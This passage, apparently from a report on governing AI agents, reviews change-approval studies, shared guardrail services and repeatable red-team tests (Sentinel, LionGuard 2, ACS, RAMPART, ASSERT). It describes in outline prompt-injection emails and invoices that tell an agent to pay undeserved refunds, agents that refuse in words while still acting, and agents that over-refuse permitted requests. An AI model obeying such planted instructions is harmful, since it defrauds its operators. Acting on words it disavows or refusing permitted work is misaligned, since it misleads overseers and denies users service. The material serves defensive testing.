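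The sample may also have skewed the answers. DORA publicised the survey through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass it on, which mostly reached people familiar with DevOps, a way of working that favours automation and frequent releases. More than half of the respondents were developers or operations engineers, and 1% worked in information security, so people who wait for reviews greatly outnumbered people who run them. Those who wait may have been right about the reviews, but they would not have known about many of the faults that reviewers caught in other teams' work.

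DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, together with automated tests, and would keep approval boards for coordination and major business decisions. It also found that respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. *The New Change Management*, by the research company Forrester, found that effective change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not.

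The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. DORA's leader summarises the main effect as higher throughput, often with less stability (Harvey, 2025, in *DORA 2025*). Less stable software makes checking more valuable, but the finding doesn't indicate whether the checker should come from outside the team.

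The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, used firms' own records for *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). It analysed more than 1 million changes that a sample of firms made during 2019, and collected detailed metrics from 23 firms. About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, though the FCA gives two different totals for the incidents, 13,767 and nearly 20,000. Nearly 68,000 of the changes were major ones, which usually need a review board's approval, and 3.8% of these caused an incident. The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none that year.

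The failure rates don't show whether approval boards work, although the banking article on the Team Topologies site concludes from them that boards are largely ineffective. Firms send changes to a board when they expect trouble, and major changes are more complex and harder to divide into small steps. Even with review, 3.8% of major changes failed, more than twice the average rate for all changes. If 6% would have failed without a board, the boards prevented more than a third of the failures, but if 3.8% would have failed anyway, they prevented none. The FCA's data can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows how the same changes would have turned out without review.

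A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes and rejects five, and 3.8% of the other 95 fail. If all five rejected changes would have failed, the board prevented more than half of the failures. If they were no more likely to fail than the rest, it prevented about 0.2 failures on average. Teams may also prepare more carefully because they expect the board to question them, and the board can improve a plan without rejecting it. Still, a board that rejected nothing in a year is hard to defend unless it can point to changes that it improved. The FCA suggests that many boards act more like "flight control", coordinating changes without checking their quality.

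Other results in the review point in different directions:

- Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents per change than firms with newer arrangements. Governance covers far more than approval boards, and a firm that keeps the same arrangements for years may be more stable in other ways.
- Firms that released smaller changes more often had better results, as DORA would predict. Firms that did more of their development in the DevOps style had slightly worse results, but the FCA considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion.
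- Emergency changes, for which firms speed up some of the checks, caused new incidents 1.5% of the time, slightly less than other changes. Some of the damage may have gone unrecorded because staff already had an incident open for the original problem.

Some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. The FCA links this to old systems, which probably break more often. Teams tired of waiting may also have used the emergency route. If so, the boards were seeing only part of the risk they were supposed to control.

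Both studies concern software in general, and their measures of failure would miss much of what could go wrong with the support agent. DORA counted changes that degraded a service and needed a repair, and the FCA counted interruptions to services and reductions in their quality. An agent that sends one customer's address to another, or pays a thief, may appear to be working perfectly. A security reviewer who attacks a working copy of the agent also does a different job from a board that reads change requests at a weekly meeting. The studies give the retailer good reason to stop sending routine changes to outside reviewers, but much less reason to drop the review of the agent's refund permission.

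### The disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" partly to changes that engineers made with generative AI. It also reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, as summarised in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

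Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had allowed the mistake to spread further than it should have.

The denial doesn't address some of the reporting. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and the later one omitted the reference to generative AI. CNBC reported, from internal documents, that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon could have slowed those changes without requiring a senior engineer's signature, so both accounts may be partly right. Some later commentary ignores the dispute. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for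 example, presents the extra senior reviews as fact and recommends that other companies adopt something similar.

A separate incident at Amazon Web Services may have added to the confusion. After an interruption that press reports linked to its coding tool Kiro, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said it had introduced mandatory peer review for production access. That rule applies whatever tools engineers use, whereas the reported rule for the shopping site would have applied to changes they made with AI.

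The coverage includes no failure rates from before and after the reported rule, so the episode can't show whether sign-off works, even if the rule existed. By Amazon's account of the one AI-related incident, a senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the bad advice. A technical limit on how far one change can spread would have contained the damage even if nobody noticed the error. The rule would have created an approval gate only if the senior engineer came from outside the author's team.

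Such a rule could cover far more work than its wording suggests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored by the end of the period. At a firm like that, senior engineers would have to approve nearly everything their junior and mid-level colleagues produced.

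## Guardrails run as a shared service

A reviewer examines the support agent before launch, but the agent answers emails every day after that. Guardrails check each email without making anyone wait for a reviewer. If every product team writes its own guardrails, the retailer ends up with a dozen injection filters and doesn't know which ones work. A guardrail service replaces them with one shared set.

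### One email through the service

Suppose a customer writes to a retailer that a $40 kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and asks for a refund. The retailer runs its guardrails in a gateway, a server between its applications and the models it rents.

The agent's software sends the email to the gateway with a secret key that identifies the application. The central team issues the keys and decides which models and tools each key unlocks, and the product team decides which parts of its software hold the key. The gateway uses the key to confirm that the request came from the support agent, but it can't tell from the key who wrote the email, so the product team still has to match the sender to the order.

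An input filter then scores the email for signs of prompt injection or abuse. The central team chooses the filters and sets a minimum strictness. The product team can be stricter, add its own filters and decide what happens to a flagged email, such as sending it to an employee. The filter should also check anything else the model will read, including order records and delivery notes.

If the email passes, the gateway forwards it to a model on an approved list. The central team compiles the list and negotiates data terms with the providers, while the product team picks a model and writes the agent's instructions. GovTech, the agency that builds shared technology for Singapore's government, negotiates some of these terms for other agencies. GovTech's *Generative AI*, a set of rules for government applications, requires outside services that process sensitive data to promise not to keep the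 data for more than 24 hours or train models on it. The rule also covers guardrail providers, since they receive the same text as the model.

The model returns a draft reply and a request to refund $40. An output filter checks the draft for problems such as another customer's address. The central team defines what counts as personal data. The product team might add a rule against promising compensation, and it chooses whether the software blocks a bad draft, removes the offending words or sends it to an employee.

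The refund needs a separate permission check, which compares the order number, amount and card with the order record. The central team enforces the $100 ceiling set in the agent's approval, and the product team may lower it but not raise it. The software should hold the reply until the payment system confirms the refund, so that the customer isn't promised a refund that is then blocked.

Finally, the gateway logs the application, the model version, the filter scores and the outcome of the refund request. The central team decides which fields are required, how long to keep the logs and who may read them. The product team can add its own fields, such as a complaint number. GovTech recommends tamper-resistant logs that cover tool calls, so that investigators can reconstruct what an application did.

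### Gateway, optional service or code library

The retailer could require every application to use the gateway, offer the same filters as an optional service, or publish them as a code library that developers install in their own applications.

| | Coverage | Added delay | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory gateway | Every model call, if applications have no other route to a model | A network trip and the filters, on every call | Hard |
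| Optional service | Applications whose developers choose to call it | The same, but only on the calls they send | Easy: leave out the call or ignore the answer |
| Code library | Applications that install it, in whichever version they have | The filters alone, if they run locally | Easy: remove it or never update it |

The retailer can enforce use of the gateway by keeping the model provider's keys only there and blocking direct connections. Kvant's *Access Models with Guardrails*, a cloud provider's manual, describes a looser arrangement. Each model has two names, one with guardrails and one without, so a developer can drop the protection by deleting a few letters from the model's name. A central team could make this gateway mandatory by withdrawing the unprotected names.

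An application that calls an optional guardrail service may still be unprotected. According to *HTTP API*, Datadog's documentation for a commercial guardrail, the service returns a recommended action but blocks nothing itself. If the developer doesn't write code to act on that recommendation, the application will process the attacks the service detects.

A remote service can also be slow. Fiddler, another guardrail vendor, attributes unexpected delays to network distance and surges in use. A library that runs locally avoids both problems and keeps working when the central servers fail. However, when the central team repairs a weak filter in a gateway, the repair protects every application at once, whereas each product team has to install the new version of a library, and some will take months.

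For an agent that handles money, the gateway's coverage is probably worth the delay. A research team that studies attacks would constantly set off the filters, so it needs a library or an exempt key, along with some other protection for the systems it uses. A gateway covers only traffic to and from the model. The refund request goes from the agent's software to the payment system, so the retailer has to put the permission check on that connection.

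### Sentinel and LionGuard 2

GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* describes its guardrail service, Sentinel, as a single cloud service that many agencies share, with a library of in-house and third-party filters. GovTech lists filters for offensive language, prompt injection, off-topic requests and personal data, and has planned one that detects when an application reveals its own instructions. Only Singapore's public officers and government applications can use Sentinel.

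An agency's software calls Sentinel by sending a key, the text to check and the names of the filters to run. In an example from GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024), a short test message scores 0.98 for attempted manipulation of the model and 0.29 for being off-topic. The agency decides what to do with the scores. As an illustration, GovTech suggests logging messages that score up to 0.33, warning the user for scores up to 0.66 and blocking anything higher. It would set filters to catch more in healthcare, where a missed problem could hurt someone, and to raise fewer false alarms in customer service.

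Sentinel has moved from experiment to default. In December 2024, GovTech advised against using the test version in live systems, and in May 2025 GovTech's *Sentinel* still labelled it a proof of concept. In August, UNDP's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported that agencies were piloting it alongside Litmus, a service for testing applications before launch. By November, GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) was advising agencies to apply Sentinel before going live. In April 2026, Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* described PlatformAI, where agencies build and run AI applications. It offers pre-approved commercial models with Sentinel built in.

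Agencies that use those models get the filters automatically, but Sentinel is not compulsory across the government. GovTech's rules require each product team to set safety standards for its application, test against them and add whatever guardrails it needs to meet them. The team may use the protections in its AI product, filters from Amazon or Microsoft, or GovTech's own. This lets each team choose a filter that suits its application, but it also prevents the central team from repairing every filter at once.

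GovTech's descriptions of Sentinel don't give its overall error rate or the number of applications that use it. The best figures are for LionGuard 2, its filter for offensive and harmful content. Singaporeans often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, sometimes in one sentence, and filters built for standard English handle the mixture badly. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with two stages. An OpenAI model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small classifier then uses the embedding to score the text for six kinds of harm, including hate, violence and self-harm.

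The researchers measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags). A perfect filter scores 100. On a test of Singlish, the local English-based mixture, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1, compared with 69.6 for the best commercial rival, Amazon's. LionGuard 2 had an advantage on this test because its training used the same categories. Of four general English tests, it led on two and trailed all the outside rivals on one.

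Local training data accounted for most of the difference. A version trained only on Singaporean comments averaged 80.3, while one trained only on public English datasets averaged 45.3. LionGuard 2 remained weak in Tamil, scoring 66.6 on a test where Google's filter scored 73.4. When the team added Malay and Tamil machine translations to a version trained on Singlish, its Tamil score fell from 50.9 to 23.1.

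LionGuard 2 processes about 300 tokens (word fragments) a second on one ordinary processor, so a 600-token message would take two seconds. That delay hardly matters for email but would be noticeable in a live chat. Most of that time is spent on the call to OpenAI's model, so the team expects large speed gains from processing texts in batches or reusing embeddings. GovTech also publishes a downloadable "lite" version, and its sample code pairs this version with an embedding model that developers can run themselves.

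### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the retailer's applications send 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a fraction p of requests are attacks, and the filter catches a fraction r of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

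rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

With p this small, reducing f helps far more than increasing r. If the filter caught every attack, the share would rise only to 9%. If it still caught 90% but flagged one harmless request in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the share would rise to 47%.

Test results can hide the problem because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks. If half the requests were attacks, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be real and its F1 would be 94, compared with 15 on the retailer's requests. An agency therefore can't predict from LionGuard 2's score of 88.1 what share of the alarms will be real.

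Accuracy, the share of all requests that a filter classifies correctly, is even less informative. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99% for this one. GovTech argues in its guidance that if a guardrail detects offensive language with 95% accuracy, the whole system is at least 95% safe. That would be true only if 95% were the share of offensive messages the guardrail caught, and if the messages in use resembled those in the test.

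The product team can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the score at which the filter flags a message, but it will then miss more attacks. In this comparison, the figures for the higher threshold are also invented:

| Setting | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, low threshold | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| One filter, high threshold | 700 | 999 | 41% |
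| Two filters, both with high thresholds | 910 | 1,997 | 31% |

If an employee spends a minute on each alarm, the low threshold takes about 180 hours a month and the high one takes 28. The low threshold catches 200 more attacks but raises about 46 extra alarms for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a missed attack can cost. Under the refund limits set when the agent was approved, 46 minutes of an employee's time may cost nearly as much as the attack. Without those limits, the extra checking costs little compared with a missed attack. The retailer can therefore set a higher threshold, and bother fewer customers, if it strictly limits the agent's actions.

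The last row of the table follows GovTech's advice to make each filter precise and use several. Two filters with high thresholds catch slightly more attacks than one with a low threshold, and raise a fifth as many false alarms. But the calculation assumes that the two filters' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if both were trained on similar examples.

Some product teams will block flagged emails automatically to save employees' time, which will cause 9,990 honest requests a month to fail. The product team hears from the angry customers but sees no trouble from the 900 blocked attacks. It may reasonably conclude that the filter does more harm than good and switch it off, or, if the gateway is mandatory, press the central team to loosen it for everyone. Gabriel Chua, a data scientist at GovTech, listed high false-positive rates first among the problems with traditional guardrails when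 introducing GovTech's off-topic filter.

Teams are more likely to keep a filter on if false alarms cause little disruption. The support agent could answer an email with a middling score as usual but send any refund to an employee for approval. An honest customer would then wait an hour for the money instead of having the email rejected. The central team can also start a new filter in log-only mode, which records alarms without blocking anything, and show the product team how many genuine emails it would have stopped.

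### Rules for actions

A text filter has to guess whether an email is an attack. A ban on refunds to new cards would stop a thief without that guess, however innocent the email looked. Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026 as an open standard for writing rules like this and applying them while an agent runs. Microsoft explains that text filters often process an isolated piece of text, with no indication of which tool the agent is about to use or what information it has already handled.

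ACS can check an agent at eight points: when it starts and shuts down, when it receives input and gives its final output, and before and after each call to a model or a tool. At each point, the agent's software sends ACS a snapshot of the situation, and ACS runs the relevant rule to decide whether to allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it, or escalate it for approval.

In the kettle example, the important check comes just before the refund. The snapshot would contain the amount, the order number, the card used to pay and the card receiving the refund, and ACS can add the injection filter's score. A rule could deny refunds to a different card, escalate those with a suspicious score and allow the rest. The security team would write the rule once and keep its history in one place. In Microsoft's demonstration, which uses an email agent that may not write to outsiders, the same rule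 file produces the same decision in two programming languages, so a product team could rebuild its agent without rewriting the rule. The demonstration tests consistency but doesn't measure how many harmful actions such rules prevent in practice.

Much still depends on the product team. ACS evaluates only the snapshot it receives, so if the agent's software leaves out earlier refunds, no rule can prevent a double payment. The agent's software also has to carry out the verdict. Even then, a rule can't establish whether the kettle was cracked, so a dishonest customer can still get a refund that satisfies every condition.

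Singapore is planning similar limits for its civil service. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) describes AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools that GovTech was testing before a wider launch. It includes a register of each agent's owner and activities, and its rules could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said the security layers stay the same when the government adds or replaces an outside AI tool. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) likewise describes combining ACS with verifiable identities for agents and controls that let an administrator block a particular agent.

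### When applications share a fault

An attacker who finds a weakness in a shared filter threatens all 40 applications, whereas a weakness in a separate filter would threaten only the application using it. However, the central team can then repair all 40 at once, and it has seen attacks on every one of them. Sharing therefore tends to produce fewer but larger failures. The retailer can limit the size of these failures by giving its most dangerous actions a second control of a different kind, such as the refund rule.

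Every agency that relies on LionGuard 2 alone inherits its lower accuracy in Tamil, including agencies whose developers don't speak Tamil and never tested the filter in it. Tan and colleagues publish the results for each language, so an agency that serves many Tamil speakers can plan for this by adding another filter or having employees check more of the conversations.

If the service stops responding, applications can fail closed, which means they stop until it recovers, or fail open, which means they carry on without it. The central team also has to decide how long an application should wait for a slow reply before treating the service as down. Suppose the retailer's service is down for 43 minutes in a month, or 0.1% of the time. If requests arrive evenly, failing closed delays about 1,000 of them. Failing open exposes the applications to about one attack, compared with the 100 a month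 that the filter misses when it is working.

Failing open looks sensible for ordinary questions on those figures, but the calculation assumes that attacks don't cluster during outages, and one successful attack on a powerful agent could do more harm than 1,000 delayed replies. ACS includes fail-closed handling for cases when a rule or its evidence can't be processed. A mixed policy would work better for the support agent, which could still answer questions about delivery times during an outage, while refunds waited for the service or an employee.

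A central update can break a product whose own developers have changed nothing. Suppose the central team installs a better injection filter that gives slightly higher scores to emails with quoted instructions. Customers often paste the retailer's returns instructions into their complaints, so hundreds of genuine refund requests now score above the threshold. A central team's own supplier can cause a similar problem. Tan and colleagues note that if OpenAI updates the embedding model that LionGuard 2 uses, GovTech may have to retrain the classifier and test it again.

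The central team can run a new filter silently alongside the old one and compare their decisions before switching. It can also let product teams stay on the old version for a few weeks while they test the new one. They must eventually switch, because the old version may contain the weakness that the update repairs. Under GovTech's rules, teams must repeat their safety tests after changes to models, instructions, tools or other dependencies. A shared guardrail is one of those dependencies, so the central team needs to announce changes to it early enough for product teams to test them.

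Guardrails can also give a product team false confidence. The support agent could misread the order number in the email about the kettle and refund the customer's $90 toaster instead. The email contains no attack, the reply is polite and reveals no one else's data, and the refund is below the ceiling and goes to the card used for the purchase, so every check passes and the retailer loses $50. The agent could also invent a 90-day returns policy in inoffensive language, and a general filter for harmful content would miss it because the filter has no information about the retailer's actual policy.

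AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that Singapore's media and technology regulator launched a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October 2026, with the message that no single safeguard is enough. GovTech's rules apply the same principle by requiring accuracy targets and tests in addition to safety guardrails. The product team would need to measure how often the support agent picks the right order and states the real returns policy. The central team can supply the tools for those tests, but only someone who knows the retailer's orders and policies can decide the right answers.

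## Test cases that teams can run again and again

Suppose the retailer's red team gets the support agent to pay an undeserved refund by hiding an instruction in an email. The product team fixes the fault, and the red team moves on to another product. A month later a developer rewrites the agent's instructions, and the fix stops working without anyone noticing. A reusable test case would catch this by repeating the attack every time the agent changes.

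Red teams are too small to repeat all these tests themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues count more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team between 2021 and October 2024. Microsoft says the team carried out more than 100 in 2025 alone, but a single product team that edits its agent's instructions every week makes about 50 changes a year.

### From one poisoned email to a test

The red team starts by recording the scenario. In this invented case, the email looks like a complaint about a late parcel, but further down it contains an instruction for the agent to refund a different order to the sender's card. The record includes the email, the order data the agent could see, the agent's instructions and permissions, the model version and every request the agent made to the payment system. It also includes the number of attempts, because if the attack worked in 3 of 20, a developer who applies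 a useless fix and tries the email once will see no refund 85% of the time.

The next step is to remove whatever is specific to the support agent. The parcel and the format of the order number don't matter. What matters is that a stranger's text reaches the model during a routine task and asks for an action that benefits the stranger. Another product team can then fill in its own details. For example, the retailer might have an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and schedules payments:

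| | Support agent | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Where the stranger's text enters | A customer's email | A supplier's PDF invoice |
| Routine task | Answer a complaint | Schedule a payment |
| Forbidden action | Refund someone else's order, or refund to a card that didn't pay | Pay a bank account that isn't on file for the supplier |

The invoice assistant's developers connect it to the test by writing a short program that puts the poisoned invoice in a test folder, starts the assistant and reports which payments it requested. Both teams should use a copy of the payment system that moves no real money.

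The test should define failure by what the agent does, because its reply can be misleading. The agent might refuse in writing and issue the refund anyway. It might also request a refund that the payment system rejects under the limits set at approval. The retailer loses nothing in that case, but the email still fooled the model. The test should therefore record attempted and completed refunds separately. If it counted only completed ones, the model could become much easier to fool, and nobody would find out until someone relaxed the limits.

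An agent that refused every request would pass this test, so the team also needs a test with an honest email, such as one from a customer who should get a refund because their kettle arrived cracked.

The team then chooses a pass mark, such as eight safe runs out of ten, and adds the test to the build process so that it runs after every change to the agent's instructions, tools or filters. Scheduled runs are also useful because the provider may alter the rented model.

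Tests eventually become outdated. If the retailer starts allowing refunds to gift cards, an old test may block correct behaviour, and if it takes away the agent's refund permission, the test can't fail and only costs money. Each test needs an owner who occasionally checks whether it still matches the product. If the agent has passed a test for a year, the team could run it monthly instead of on every change, but deleting it would be risky because a replacement model might fail it.

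### How RAMPART runs the test

Microsoft released RAMPART, an open-source framework for tests like these, in May 2026. It runs on top of PyRIT, a toolkit that Microsoft's red team began as a set of scripts in 2022 and published in 2024. PyRIT generates attack prompts, sends them to an AI system, scores the responses and uses the scores to choose its next prompt. In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft used it to generate several thousand malicious prompts and evaluate the responses in hours instead of weeks.

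Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* explains that security researchers use PyRIT to look for unknown weaknesses in a finished system, while engineers use RAMPART during development. Engineers write RAMPART tests in pytest, a standard tool for testing Python software, so safety tests sit beside their other tests and can block a change in the same way.

The product team must supply an adapter, a thin layer of code that connects its agent to RAMPART. The adapter opens a session with the agent, sends it a request and returns the reply, along with any tool calls and side effects it can observe. The team also writes the code that plants the poisoned content, unless it can use a built-in option such as the one for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. RAMPART supplies the attack procedure, the checks and the reports, according to Microsoft's *Overview* of the framework.

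For the poisoned email, a run would go like this:

1. RAMPART places the email in a test mailbox and waits until the agent can see it.
2. It asks the agent to deal with its new mail.
3. It checks whether the agent made a forbidden refund request.
4. It removes the email, even if the test has crashed, so that leftover text can't affect the next run.
5. It reports the run as safe, unsafe or undetermined.

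If the conversation has several turns, one successful attack makes the whole run unsafe, however well the agent behaves afterwards.

The checks can detect a particular tool call, a pattern in the reply or a side effect such as a web request, and engineers can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". A check only establishes whether something happened, so the same refund can mean failure in an attack test and success in what RAMPART calls a probe, which tests for good behaviour. The retailer could therefore use one check for both the poisoned email and the honest customer with the cracked kettle.

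A badly chosen adapter can make the refund test worthless. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* warns that if an adapter reports only the agent's text, the check for a tool call never detects one. Microsoft's *Attacks* explains that RAMPART counts an attack as failed, and the agent as safe, when the check detects nothing. With such an adapter, the refund test would pass on every build even if the agent issued forbidden refunds. Before relying on the test, the product team should connect a dummy agent that always issues the forbidden refund and make sure the test fails.

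RAMPART can repeat a test as many times as the engineer chooses, with a fresh session each time. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team responsible for the tool, told IT Brew that an agent may refuse an attack twice and give in the third time, and that attackers will also keep trying. The engineer sets the minimum share of runs that must be safe. The default is 100%, but Microsoft's examples often use 80%. Runs that end in an error don't count as safe, so a broken test environment can't produce a pass.

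Microsoft's *pytest Integration* is confusing about marks below 100%. It says that a mark of 80% requires at least 80% of runs to be safe, but also that any unsafe run fails the whole group. These rules could both hold if the other 20% covered only errors and undetermined runs, but the same page presents the mark as an allowance for agents that behave inconsistently. A team can find out which rule its version follows by testing a dummy agent that misbehaves in one run in ten.

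Engineers write the tests, run them and treat a failure like any other bug, which Microsoft describes as a deliberate reversal of the traditional division of work. An engineer who gives the support agent a new tool can add a test for it in the same change, when the possible misuses are easiest to remember. But that engineer wants to finish the feature and can choose a lenient pass mark. The security team could set minimum pass marks for dangerous actions, much as it sets the minimum strictness of shared filters.

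The best example of RAMPART in use comes from Microsoft's incident response team. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Siva Kumar says the team took one reported vulnerability, generated 100 variants and tested its fixes against all of them. He says this took hours, where experts would have needed weeks. The account comes from RAMPART's maker, and it doesn't establish how many later attacks the fixes stopped.

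RAMPART's ready-made attacks also cover only prompt injection through content the agent reads. That suits the support agent, but a team worried about anything else has to write more of the test itself. Hatem Ayad, a Microsoft veteran who is now chief technology officer of Clarvos, told IT Brew that users have to be close to Microsoft's ecosystem. The adapter should allow RAMPART to work with other systems, though a retailer with its own mail system will have to write more code than one that keeps its files in OneDrive.

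### What an 80% pass mark means

Suppose each run of a test is independent and the agent behaves safely with probability p. The chance of at least k safe runs out of n is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs are safe. With an 80% mark, k is 8 for 10 runs and 40 for 50 runs:

| How often the agent is really safe | Chance of passing with 10 runs | Chance of passing with 50 runs |
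|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 8% |
| 80% | 68% | 58% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

With 10 runs, an agent well below the pass mark passes more than a third of the time, and one well above it fails 7% of the time. With 50 runs, these errors fall to about 8% and 1%. Some of Microsoft's examples use only three runs with an 80% mark, so all three runs have to be safe, since two out of three is 67%. An agent that is safe 90% of the time would fail that test 27% of the time.

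Developers can also defeat the test by repeating it until the agent passes. An agent that is safe 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing one 10-run test, but a 76% chance of passing at least one of three. The build process should keep the results of every attempt and combine them.

An 80% pass mark is too low for harmful actions, even if the test is perfectly accurate. An agent that just meets it obeys one poisoned email in five, so a thief who sends ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one refund. For unauthorised refunds, a single unsafe run should block the change. The 80% mark is better suited to behaviour where an occasional failure does little harm, such as asking for an order number before looking up a parcel. It can also reveal a sudden drop in reliability, which is the purpose given in Microsoft's documentation.

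That stricter rule still needs many runs. An agent that gives in 5% of the time has a 60% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with no failures, which is about 3/n when n is large. After 300 runs without a failure, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

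If the agent grants 1% of fraudulent refund requests, a thief who sends 300 emails has a 95% chance of getting at least one refund. To rule out a weakness that a patient thief would find, the retailer has to make at least as many attempts as the thief would.

The build check described earlier sends 50 different injection emails once each. If each had a 1% chance of producing a refund, the agent would pass the check about 60% of the time. Sending each email 300 times would take 15,000 runs and cost $300 at two cents a run. The retailer might do that overnight before a major release and run a much smaller set on every change. The payment system's limits are much cheaper to test. A rule that rejects refunds to new cards gives the same result every time, so developers can check it with a few well-chosen cases.

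More tests also mean more false alarms. Suppose the retailer has 100 tests, and each has a 1% chance of failing when nothing is wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a build is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Developers who see false alarms that often will soon stop investigating test failures. For only 5% of builds to have a false alarm, each test's false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 2,000. If the tests share a cause of failure, such as an unreliable test server, the alarms will tend to occur together and affect fewer builds.

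When a test of less serious behaviour fails, the build process could run it another 50 times before blocking the change. But an unauthorised refund in a properly built test is a real failure that a customer could reproduce, even if it happens only once in 1,000 runs.

### Tests from written policies and tests as a service

A RAMPART test of the poisoned email starts from an attack that someone has already found. ASSERT, another open-source tool from Microsoft, released in June 2026, starts from written requirements. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* gives the example of a support agent that should issue refunds below a threshold, escalate likely fraud and decline requests outside the policy. General measures of helpfulness or toxicity wouldn't test any of those rules.

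ASSERT first uses a model to turn the requirements into a detailed list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which developers and policy experts can correct. It then generates test conversations, some ordinary and some hostile, across conditions that the developer chooses, such as the type of request or the tools available. It runs these tests against the agent and records the replies, tool calls and intermediate steps. Finally, a judge model labels each run, explains the label, and cites the rule and the action behind it.

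If the retailer's policy allows refunds within 30 days, the tests might include requests on day 29 and day 31. Writing these tests could also show that the policy doesn't specify whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery. ASSERT can draft an answer, but someone at the retailer has to decide.

Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house method on five behaviours and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. It also produced about half as many cases in which every model behaved the same way, which are of little use for comparing models. The gain in coverage is modest, and Microsoft chose the baseline. A test of a travel-planning agent better shows why detailed results are useful. Across the same five scenarios, the agent refused too much in 40% and violated its policy in 60%. A developer who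 saw only a combined score might have made the agent more cautious overall and worsened the excessive refusals.

GovTech's Litmus requires less work from the product team because the central team maintains a set of approved safety tests and runs them as a service. According to GovTech Singapore's *Features & Roadmap* (2025), agencies can trigger the tests with every code change and add their own cases. GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* (2025) still labelled the service a proof of concept in May 2025. By April 2026, Thian was describing it as the testing counterpart to the Sentinel guardrails.

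Litmus grew out of a pilot described in *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying attack templates to the basic set. The tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before launch. The researchers wanted a rough measure of resistance to simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user, so the tests don't cover determined attackers.

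| | RAMPART | ASSERT | Litmus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A known attack, an incident or an expected behaviour | Written requirements | A central set of safety tests |
| Who writes the tests | The product team's engineers | A model drafts them and people revise them | The central team, with additions from agencies |
| What the checks examine | Tool calls, side effects and replies | The full record, including tool calls | Replies, in the pilot |

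Goh and colleagues tested each chatbot only by sending it text and judging its replies. This method makes it easy to connect many applications to one service, and it tests the whole application, including its instructions and filters. However, it would miss a refund that the agent issued while writing a harmless reply. The retailer could use a service like Litmus to test for offensive language and common manipulation, and write its own refund tests that can read the payment records.

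The researchers don't recommend a universal pass score. They suggest using the first results as a baseline and examining individual failures to decide whether they are tolerable. An application with a poor score may still be acceptable if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely. Even a perfect score leaves some risk, because both the application and the judge can vary.

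### What automation left to people

Microsoft's red-teaming of more than 100 products gives some idea of how much of this work a test library can take over. Bullwinkel and colleagues used PyRIT to generate variations of prompts, disguise them with encodings, run attacks over several turns and score simple outcomes such as hate speech. Automation also let them repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it was to work. They found that basic techniques often worked as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations. This is encouraging for teams building test libraries, because simple attacks are the easiest to record and reuse.

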